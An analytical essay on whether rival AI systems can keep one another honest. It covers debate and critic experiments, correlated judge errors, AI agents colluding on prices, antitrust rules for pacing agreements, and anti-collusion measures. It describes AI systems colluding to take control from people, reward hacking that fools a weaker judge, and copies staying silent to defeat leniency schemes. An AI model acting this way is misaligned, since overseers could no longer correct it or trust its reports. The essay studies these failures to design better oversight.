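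The effect of party loyalty on American checks and balances supports McCluskey's argument. The book's preference for voluntary cooperation doesn't rebut it, because Sotheby's and Christie's cooperated voluntarily at their customers' expense.

McCluskey had more hope for Drexler's approach. He saw a 50 percent chance that it would give people enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice. But he doubted that typical software developers would accept the extra costs unless concern about collusion became widespread.

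### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, thinks that rivalry between such systems would fail. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The systems would all do better by cooperating with one another than by exposing one another.
2. They could predict one another's reasoning much better than people could predict theirs.
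3. So they would find a way to cooperate, even if people couldn't foresee how.

The first premise assumes that the systems want something beyond completing their tasks. In a 2018 talk, Drexler gave the example of a program that translates books. It might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, but he wouldn't call it an agent. If such a program has no goals outside the task, it has no reason to deceive anyone or make a side agreement. Drexler accepts that some services, such as driving a car, need agents, but he expects their tasks to have limits on time and resources. Nobody knows whether training on limited tasks reliably produces systems with limited goals, and much of the disagreement depends on this.

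If the systems do have lasting goals, the next issue is whether those goals are opposed or merely different. One reply to Yudkowsky was that two systems that want to remake the world in different ways are in total conflict. But suppose they can either expose each other, which leaves people in control and is worth 0 to both, or take control together and toss a coin for it. As with the executive and the legislature, let *b* measure how much each dislikes the other's gains. Then the coin toss is worth

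½ × 1 − ½ × *b* = ½(1 − *b*).

If the two systems' goals are exact opposites, *b* is 1 and they gain nothing by cooperating. If each is indifferent to the other's success, *b* is 0, the toss is worth a half, and both prefer it to leaving people in control. Their alliance might break down, but people would already have lost control by then.

Developers can easily give two systems opposed rewards, so that one loses whatever the other gains. But Yudkowsky argues that making the systems' goals exact opposites would take far more control over those goals than present training methods provide. A system rewarded for winning arguments may also develop another goal, and its opponent may share that goal.

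A system with partly humane goals might also side with people against the others. Yudkowsky thinks people would be poor allies because they can't predict the systems well enough to know which would keep a bargain. If people could predict this, they could negotiate with a single system and would not need rival systems.

The second premise is stronger for systems that can study one another than for systems kept apart. Program equilibrium, for example, requires each program to read the other's code. A critic that sees only the answer it is checking has to guess who else is checking, and a clever one would realise that some of the others may be quite unlike it. McCluskey adds that evolution selected people heavily for their ability to understand one another, while developers will probably prioritise that skill less. He therefore doubts that AI systems of roughly human ability will manage the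 close cooperation that Yudkowsky describes. Copies of one model are an exception, because they may act alike without needing to understand each other.

Even if the systems want to cooperate and understand one another, each may fear that another will report the plan first. Suppose each gains 10 if all keep the plan secret and loses 10 if another reveals it, while the first to report gains 1. Each thinks every other system has an independent 95 percent chance of staying silent. With two systems, silence is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so both keep quiet. With 20 systems, the chance that the other 19 all stay silent is only 38 percent. Silence is then worth about −2.5, so each does better to report.

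This calculation favours large ensembles over pairs, and some people who accept Drexler's argument for ensembles agree with Yudkowsky about unconstrained pairs. Greater numbers protect people only when a single dissenter can spoil the plan, as when hiding a fault requires the silence of everyone who could reveal it. They don't protect dictators, who often keep their inner circles small to prevent plots, because a coup needs only enough supporters. The dissenters also have to be independent. If 20 copies always decide alike, none of them risks another reporting the fault, and silence is worth 10 again.

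Yudkowsky also objects that systems built to catch one another's lies have to be good at thinking about deception. He would prefer a system that thinks only about an engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts reasoning about minds.

His main argument gives good reason to think that systems with lasting goals would want a side agreement unless their goals were exact opposites. It doesn't show that they could make one through narrow channels with partners they know little about. For such systems, Drexler's design depends on rivalry and protects people by deliberately making coordination harder. If the systems could make binding agreements without difficulty, people could rely only on those that had no stake in deceiving them, wanted exactly opposite outcomes or cared about the people they served.

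### Debate before a weaker judge

The best-studied way of setting AI systems against each other is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which answer is right. Developers can use the verdicts to train the debaters. The proposal rests on the idea that convincing someone of a lie is harder than refuting it.

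If one debater's reward is *r* and the other's is 1 − *r*, the total is always 1. Debaters that care only about this reward can't both gain from a side agreement, however easily they could make one, just as two neighbours can't both gain land by moving the fence between their gardens. The protection disappears if both debaters want something the reward doesn't measure, such as the saved effort that could tempt Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates to collude.

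Experiments have mostly tested whether debate helps the judge, rather than whether the debaters collude. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains over consultancy in tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the debaters had no such advantage. In those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from revealing hidden evidence, rather than from better reasoning about evidence everyone could see.

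Consultancy was also an easy method to beat because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the consultant in these experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyzed earlier research on supervising AI and found that human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

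*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) dropped the requirement that systems defend answers they would not have chosen. One system solved a coding problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and a judge who could see the problem and the answer gave a verdict. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic with no better judgment than the judge adds little.

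Training is a harder test, because a system has many chances to discover what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems, with the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model, the judge, as the reward. When the model trained without a critic, it learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell.

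The researchers then had the same model also act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 percent and no longer fell with further training. Rewarding the model directly for correct answers, which requires knowing them, produced a peak of 77.3 percent.

In early trials, though, the critic won on almost every problem by writing very long critiques. Like the prosecutor's prisoners, it followed its incentives. It was rewarded for persuading the judge, and long critiques did that whether or not the solution was wrong. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain real errors.

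The solver and the critic were the same model, yet training made it compete effectively in each role. This is encouraging evidence that copies of a model can oppose each other when their rewards are opposed. But Kenton and colleagues gave the copies nothing to gain by cooperating, so the result is only weak evidence about systems that share a goal outside the game.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges who may start with the wrong belief. The researchers recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of the judges in each experiment started with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims, with three turns each. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it at about 50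 percent. The improvement from debate is substantial, but the result is only 7.6 points above chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

AI judges gave mixed results. When the researchers didn't tell the models to hold a particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

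Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss the debates. Discussion among seven judges based on different models raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. The experiment tested how well judges found the truth, not whether they resisted collusion, but the results suggest that adding copies is a poor substitute for the diversity that Drexler wanted.

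Debate may also become less useful as the gap in ability between judge and debaters grows. Elasky and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared four games representing ways to supervise AI. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

### When the critic makes the same mistake

Two AI systems can approve the same bad answer without colluding if neither can detect what is wrong with it. Rewarding a critic for reporting faults doesn't help if it hasn't found any. Making side agreements harder doesn't help either, because the systems haven't made one.

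To measure how often models share mistakes, researchers first have to allow for chance. Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent, so their results will match 82 percent of the time. A common measure compares the matches that researchers observe with this expected share:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

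If the results actually match 91 percent of the time, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Both models are then wrong together 5.5 percent of the time, so a critic of this kind would miss more than half of the other model's errors, compared with a tenth if their errors were unrelated.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to take into account whether models gave the same wrong answer and how confident they were. They found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, getting 51 percent right against the Qwen model's 41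 percent. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, which is a problem for plans that rely on one strong model to check another.

Using a critic from another company helps only in part. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more closely correlated between models from the same developer, but also between models that are individually accurate. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose pairs. They compressed 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, since two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten other tests, using a score on which 0 means no more shared errors than chance would produce. The pairs with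 the most patterns in common averaged 0.167, and those with the fewest averaged 0.086. How much the answers differed in meaning was almost unrelated to the score, so a developer who picks a critic on that basis may gain very little.

Adding more judges has the same limitation. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, averaging the verdicts of *K* judges reduces random error only as much as averaging

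*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are worth one and a half independent ones, and 100 judges are worth just under two.

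## The case for letting coordination become cheap

Rivalry protects people, but it also prevents agreements that nearly everyone would welcome. Litigants who can't trust each other waste money fighting over evidence, and a president and legislature who can't agree may leave a country without a reform it needs. If AI agents make agreements much easier to reach, the gains from useful deals might outweigh the harm from collusion.

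### Why more cooperation might help most people

Dafoe and colleagues gave three reasons for their hypothesis that large, widely shared gains in cooperative ability leave people better off overall. The simplest is that cooperation, by definition, benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. If almost everyone gets better at cooperating, the direct benefits should often outweigh the side effects, though they admit that this depends on the circumstances.

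The side effects are larger in the earlier cartel example, where raising the price from 2 to 6 gains the firms 16 and costs their customers 24. But only the firms can cooperate in that example. If thousands of customers could agree just as easily, they might all refuse to buy at 6. The argument therefore depends on whether the potential victims can organise too, and it is weak if companies get capable agents years before their customers do.

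Dafoe and colleagues also expect gains in coercive ability to cancel out. Understanding what someone wants helps you offer them a deal, but it also helps you threaten them. If two chess players both train, neither gains much advantage, whereas two people who both learn to cooperate are better off. The comparison works best for coercion that only moves wealth around. Dafoe and colleagues think deterrence often restrains destructive coercion, as it has between nuclear powers.

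Coercive skills cancel out only if both sides improve by about the same amount and both know they are in a contest. The people Lord's friendly lawsuit would have harmed couldn't resist it at first, however skilled they were, because they didn't know about it. Deterrence also has to keep working, since a single nuclear war could do more harm than decades of restraint had prevented.

The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have done better than smaller, parasitic or quarrelsome ones. Single cells gave way to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities, states and global trade. But a structure can succeed without treating its members well, as many empires did. Dafoe and colleagues also think that competition between groups plausibly drove these changes. If so, history shows the benefits of cooperating within groups that still had rivals. It is much weaker evidence about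 what would happen if the rivals cooperated too.

### Paying people not to do harm

The best reply to the worry that deals will harm outsiders comes from the Coase theorem. If those outsiders can also bargain with little effort or expense, they can pay the parties not to make a deal whenever the harm is greater than the gain.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that personal AI agents could make such bargains routine. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma asks for a high fee to let diesel trucks use the street. A delivery company's agent then either pays the residents or picks another route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the fee at once.

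In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could make markets much cheaper to use and give someone who buys a home once a decade the bargaining power of someone who trades every day.

Some useful markets may barely exist without AI agents to negotiate deals. AI companies and copyright holders had made about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026). But negotiating by hand with every writer and photographer would probably cost more than most of the licences are worth. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that agents negotiate access, credit and payment for each work. They also propose supervising the agents, because they expect them to collude in some cases.

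If the cartel is free to charge 6, its customers would gain 24 from a price cut to 2 and the firms would lose 16. Both sides would therefore be better off if the customers paid the firms between 16 and 24 a year to make the cut. The table shows the outcomes if the customers pay 20 and if the cartel can charge each customer the most that customer would pay.

| | Customers | Firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
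| Competition at a price of 2 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Cartel at a price of 6 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Customers pay the cartel 20 to charge 2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Cartel charges each customer the most they would pay | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The payment removes the waste of 8, as the Coase theorem predicts. But customers keep only 12, or between 8 and 16 depending on how well they bargain, compared with 32 under competition.

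Customers do much better if they start with a right to the competitive price. The firms would then have to buy permission to charge 6, and they would offer at most 16, while the higher price would cost customers 24. The price would therefore stay at 2, with no side payment. Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle who starts with which rights, and he leaves that choice to existing law and democratic politics. The ban on price-fixing gives customers something close to this right, which a secret cartel takes without offering to pay for it. Krier's argument is therefore no reason to repeal the ban.

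### What the victims would need

Even if every customer wants the cartel to be paid, each would rather the others paid it. Suppose 1,000 identical customers each owe 0.02 towards the payment of 20, and each gains 0.024 from the lower price. A customer who refuses to pay keeps the whole 0.024 as long as enough others pay. If more than a fifth refuse, the firms receive less than 16 and go back to charging 6.

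The firms could solve this by selling at 2 only to customers who have paid a membership fee, which agents could easily arrange. But if the cartel refuses to sell to non-members at any price, it can raise the fees until they take the whole 32. That is easier if the customers' agents reveal how much their owners would pay. Krier thinks cryptographic methods could let agents bargain without revealing this.

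Some goods, such as clean air or a street without an ugly building, can't be limited to the people who pay for them. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, one of them may demand an absurd price. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately states the lowest price they would accept, and software turns these into a single offer. He thinks nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone gets the same price.

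But the owner whose minimum sets the price can gain by overstating it. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 60, and the developer would pay each of them up to 80. The common price has to be at least 60, and the third owner can raise it to 75 by claiming that 75 is her minimum. She risks losing the deal only if she overestimates what the developer will pay. Krier has another remedy for this, a regular tax on the price each owner claims. An owner who tries to block a building by claiming her home is worth 10 million would then pay tax on 10 million.

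Paying people not to do harm can also encourage threats. Suppose a factory would lose its owner 10 a year and do 50 of damage to the neighbours. Nobody would build it for its products, but if the neighbours would pay 30 to keep it from opening, the owner could profit by threatening to build it. The neighbours should ignore the threat unless the owner can commit to building at a loss, but a technology that makes an agent's promises believable could also make its threats believable. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that joint commitments, such as contracts, may favour cooperation over coercion more than one-sided commitments do. Allowing only joint commitments would stop the factory owner but not a cartel, since all the cartel's members consent.

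Every customer also needs a capable and loyal agent. Krier suggests vouchers, or a basic allowance of computing power, for people who couldn't otherwise afford one. He expects competition between providers to keep agents loyal, because users can quickly abandon an agent that serves somebody else. His scheme therefore depends on providers continuing to compete. If they could collude as easily as everyone else can bargain, they could all sell agents that favour the same sellers.

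Loyal agents can still leave people worse off as a group. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which are now so easy to send that many firms report receiving several times as many as in earlier years. Each applicant has reason to send more, but employers then struggle to tell who is suitable or has made a real effort.

Krier also sees limits to bargaining. Courts still have to enforce the agreements, and nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a deadly pathogen. He leaves catastrophic risks of that kind to the state. Some AI developers would like to reduce these risks through agreements with one another, but competition law may hinder them.

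### When competitors want to slow down together

Suppose two AI companies would both prefer to test their models thoroughly, but each would lose customers if it alone took the time. Like the case of the litigants who hid evidence, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which outsiders may want the players to cooperate. Rivalry brings subscribers better models sooner, but everyone, including people who never use the models, bears the risk of an accident.

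*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines which agreements American antitrust law might forbid. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as *per se* illegal, condemning them without examining their effects. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Courts judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

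Felstead thinks developers could probably defend sharing accident reports or testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 with models already publicly released. They would be at much greater risk if they set a minimum price for their safest models, even to pay for safety research, or agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers. Exchanging release dates could also be risky, because it might help them compete less without a formal agreement.

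A joint pause is the hardest case because it restricts output on purpose. Felstead considers four versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails a safety test | High, because a court may find it illegal *per se* |
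| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and all pause if it reports a failure | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| The law requires a pause | None |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge such research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities owe damages only for the actual harm, instead of three times that amount. But the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that are open to review, limited in time and tied to a specific danger.

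Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance about the risks of advanced AI models, though it might not cover a mutual promise to stop training. Developers can already ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a particular plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue even if the reply is favourable.

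In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

### The proposals of 2026

The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress too fast to control, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet.

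Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. Coordination between companies was harder, and Amodei wrote that some of it would need government support. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* quotes a footnote in which he mentions "waivers of antitrust restrictions". The companies might agree, for example, to limit the computing power they use for training or their use of AI to improve AI.

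Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither had endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI also disagreed about the law. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so.

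Competition officials were unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted protection from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, suggested that existing law already left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the department's antitrust division under the previous administration, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption.

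Woodward also referred to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. The statement is a good precedent for warning a competitor about a dangerous flaw, but a poor one for agreeing how fast to develop new models, because it deliberately excluded sensitive matters such as output and strategic plans. The officials and the developers may therefore have been talking about different kinds of cooperation.

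Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow development for safety, but object to private companies deciding it among themselves.

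Lawyers disagree about how a court would view an agreement between AI companies to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have trapped themselves by talking about slowing down when they could have talked about developing safety procedures together, with later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law allows restrictions necessary for a useful collaboration.

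*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and govern the pace of development more generally. Companies that slowed down because a law required it would face no antitrust risk, but Congress would have to pass the law, and President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

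Amodei also defended one kind of rivalry, competition for staff, which can make companies safer. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In December, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to have this influence, which makes its competitors race harder too.

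### Safety agreements that shelter a cartel

Useful collaboration can turn harmful, as it did among European carmakers. According to Clubic, they worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers could similarly use the minimum in a shared safety standard as a reason not to spend more on safety.

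A shared standard can also keep competitors out. AI Central notes that a company that helps decide how safe a model must be has some influence over when its rivals can release their models. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to the largest companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown that also holds back its rivals.

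The danger may still be real. Suppose a six-month pause would cost subscribers 10, save the developers 6 and prevent expected harm of 30 to the public. The pause would clearly be worthwhile. But the developers would agree to it for the savings even if it prevented no harm, so their willingness to sign isn't evidence that it is needed. Someone who doesn't share in the savings has to judge whether it is.

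Outside evaluators could help monitor a safety agreement, but a cartel needs monitoring just as much. An evaluator serves the public when it reports that a developer has cut corners on safety. If it mainly assures each developer that the others haven't sped up, it serves the developers, as the Zurich trust company served the cartonboard cartel.

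## Measures against collusion, carried over to AI agents

Authorities already have many ways of making collusion harder for people. Idowu and colleagues sort them into five groups and suggest how designers could apply each to AI agents. The table shows which parts of coordination each group of measures makes harder for people, and the main difficulty in applying it to colluding AI agents.

| Measures | What they make harder for people | Main difficulty with AI agents |
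|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, such as fines and bans | Keeping the deal secret, because discovery costs more | A banned agent can return as a near-copy |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Enforcing the deal, because any member may confess | Copies may all stay silent |
| Monitoring and auditing | Keeping the deal secret | Copies can act alike without any deal |
| Market design, such as sealed bids | Agreeing terms and watching for cheating | Copies may choose the same price without seeing one another |
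| Governance, such as rotating inspectors | Finding a partner among the overseers | A new overseer may have the old one's blind spots |

Idowu and colleagues ran no experiments, but other researchers have tested some of these measures on simulated firms.

### Banning an agent that can come back

An Australian court fined two Sydney waste companies, Bingo Industries and Aussie Skips, for agreeing to raise their prices, and barred their former chief executives from managing companies for five years. Such a ban works because an executive can't become a different person to avoid it, but an AI agent can be altered slightly and released again. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who changes a banned model's parameters by 1 percent and releases it under a new name. Nobody has settled how much a model has to change before it counts as a new agent.

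Suppose collusion earns a firm 10 a day, a trading platform takes 30 days to catch and ban the firm's agent, and a replacement costs 50. The firm makes 300 from each agent, so it can afford to replace the agent every month. If the platform instead fines the firm 400 each time, collusion loses money, and it no longer matters much whether the replacement is really a new agent. The firm could still hide behind a series of shell companies, so the platform has to know who owns each one.

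### A penalty in the learning rule

Designers can also penalise an agent while it learns. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2024) simulated two competing platforms that each charged one price to buyers and another to sellers. Q-learning programs set the prices over 500 million rounds. The paper scored the platforms' profit on a scale from 0, the profit they would make by competing, to 1, the profit a cartel would make. In two markets where users strongly valued having other users on the same platform, the score was above 0.7.

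The researchers then reduced a program's reward whenever it charged more than the average:

penalty = ρ × (own price − average price).

The score fell to about 0.3 when ρ was 0.2 in one market and 0.3 in the other. The programs had reached about the same score without a penalty when users didn't care who else was on the platform, so these penalties removed only part of the collusion. Larger penalties could push profits below the competitive level.

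To use this method, a regulator only has to see prices and have the power to change the firms' software. It doesn't have to recognise collusion. However, the penalty discourages a platform from leading a price rise, not from keeping a high price that both platforms already charge. If one platform charges 6 and the other 5, the average is 5.5 and the platform charging 6 incurs a penalty of 0.5ρ, but if both charge 6, neither incurs a penalty. Lee's Gemini agents all opened at exactly 3.00, so they would have incurred no penalty in that round.

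It is also unclear how much of the original score came from threats of retaliation. The programs valued a unit of profit in the next round at only 0.05 of a unit now, while the two firms in the earlier cartel example need a value of at least 0.5 to sustain a high price. Chica and colleagues think their programs did learn tacit collusion, but the penalty may partly have corrected poor learning. The right penalty size also varies between markets, so a regulator would have to set it separately for each.

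### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with an enforced one. Two firms run by language models chose how much to make of two products, and each could profit by leaving one product to the other firm. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs.

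The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second added a written ban to the firms' instructions. In the third, a simple program checked the public results of each round for warning signs, such as firms changing their output together or each dominating one product. A second program then issued warnings, fined firms 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, or suspended them. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits to reduce their fines.

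| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, though the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both firms were GPT-5 Mini. The enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings, but the firms did not always obey them. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

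The collusion score measured how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. Both were also warning signs that could lead to a fine, so the experiment mainly shows that firms did less of what the program punished. Two firms that each made the same small amount of both products could have raised prices and still had a low score. The program might have caught them, because it also checked for firms whose output stayed too similar. The fall in profit is better evidence that competition increased, although the fines may explain part of the fall.

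### What the overseer has to recognise

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that enforcement deters collusion if the chance of a penalty times its size at least equals the gain from colluding. This assumes that the overseer never penalizes firms that compete. Suppose a firm earns 100 a round by competing and 120 by colluding, and the fine is 35 percent of its profit. If the overseer fines colluding firms 60 percent of the time and never fines competing ones, a colluding firm keeps 94.8 on average, less than the 100 it would earn by competing. But if the overseer also wrongly fines competing firms 30 percent of the time, they keep only 89.5 on average, so colluding is more profitable.

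Small fines can also fail. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents using a small DeepSeek model set prices for two firms. Competing firms would have charged 1.47 and a cartel 1.93. The agents charged 1.67 on average, and adding a language model as a "Warden" with the power to fine them only lowered this to 1.64. The fines were generally a few percent of profit, far below those in the *Institutional AI* experiment. This is probably one reason they had so little effect, though the two experiments also used different kinds of overseer and market.

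Telling the DeepSeek agents to avoid collusion made customers worse off by raising the price to 1.90, and the firms' profits also fell. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better. A written ban may therefore work for some models, but a regulator would have to test each one.

Unlike an AI judge, the overseer in *Institutional AI* was a program with fixed thresholds and no interests of its own, so the firms could not bribe it. They could still have learned to stay just inside its limits.

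### Confessions from copies

Leniency works on people because each conspirator fears that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering AI agents the same bargain. They describe a scheme by Banerjee (2023) that protects the first agent to cut its price. If the other agents cut their prices to punish it, the overseer makes up its lost revenue. In theory, every agent then hurries to cut its price first, and the overseer never has to pay.

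Copies of an agent that make the same decisions could defeat a system like this. Suppose two agents have been colluding, their scheme is about to end anyway, and the overseer has a one in five chance of catching them without a confession. The penalty is 40, but the first to confess avoids it. If both confess at once, the overseer picks at random which one counts as first.

| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
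|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays silent** | Pays 8 on average | Pays 40 |
| **Agent confesses** | Pays 0 | Pays 20 on average |

An agent that treats its partner's choice as separate from its own will confess, because confessing costs less whatever the partner does. But two copies that are certain to make the same choice can only both confess and pay 20 each on average, or both stay silent and pay 8 each. Silence becomes cheaper once each agent thinks its partner is more than about 77 percent likely to make the same choice.

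Whether copies would reason this way is as uncertain as it is for Tucker's two prisoners. If they don't, the overseer gets two confessions instead of none. The overseer could make confessing attractive whether or not they reason this way by pardoning all agents that confess simultaneously. But agents that knew this could collude until an investigation began and then confess together, so the offer would have to end before the investigation starts.

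Another option is to reward a separate whistleblower agent, preferably one built on a different model. But the reward has to outweigh any bribe, as with the building inspector. Idowu and colleagues add that agents might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

### When nobody meant to collude

If copies of an AI agent independently arrive at the same high price, they have no agreement to confess to, and investigators may find no plan and nobody who wanted one. Responsibility could lie with the company that built the model, the company that adapted it, the platform where the agents trade or the firm that used them.

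Investigators have some advantages with AI agents. They can keep records of the agents' messages, actions and stored notes, including things most executives would never write down. They can also rerun a decision without another agent's messages and see whether the price changes, which is impossible with a person. But if the price stays the same, the agents may still be setting matching prices because they are copies that think alike.

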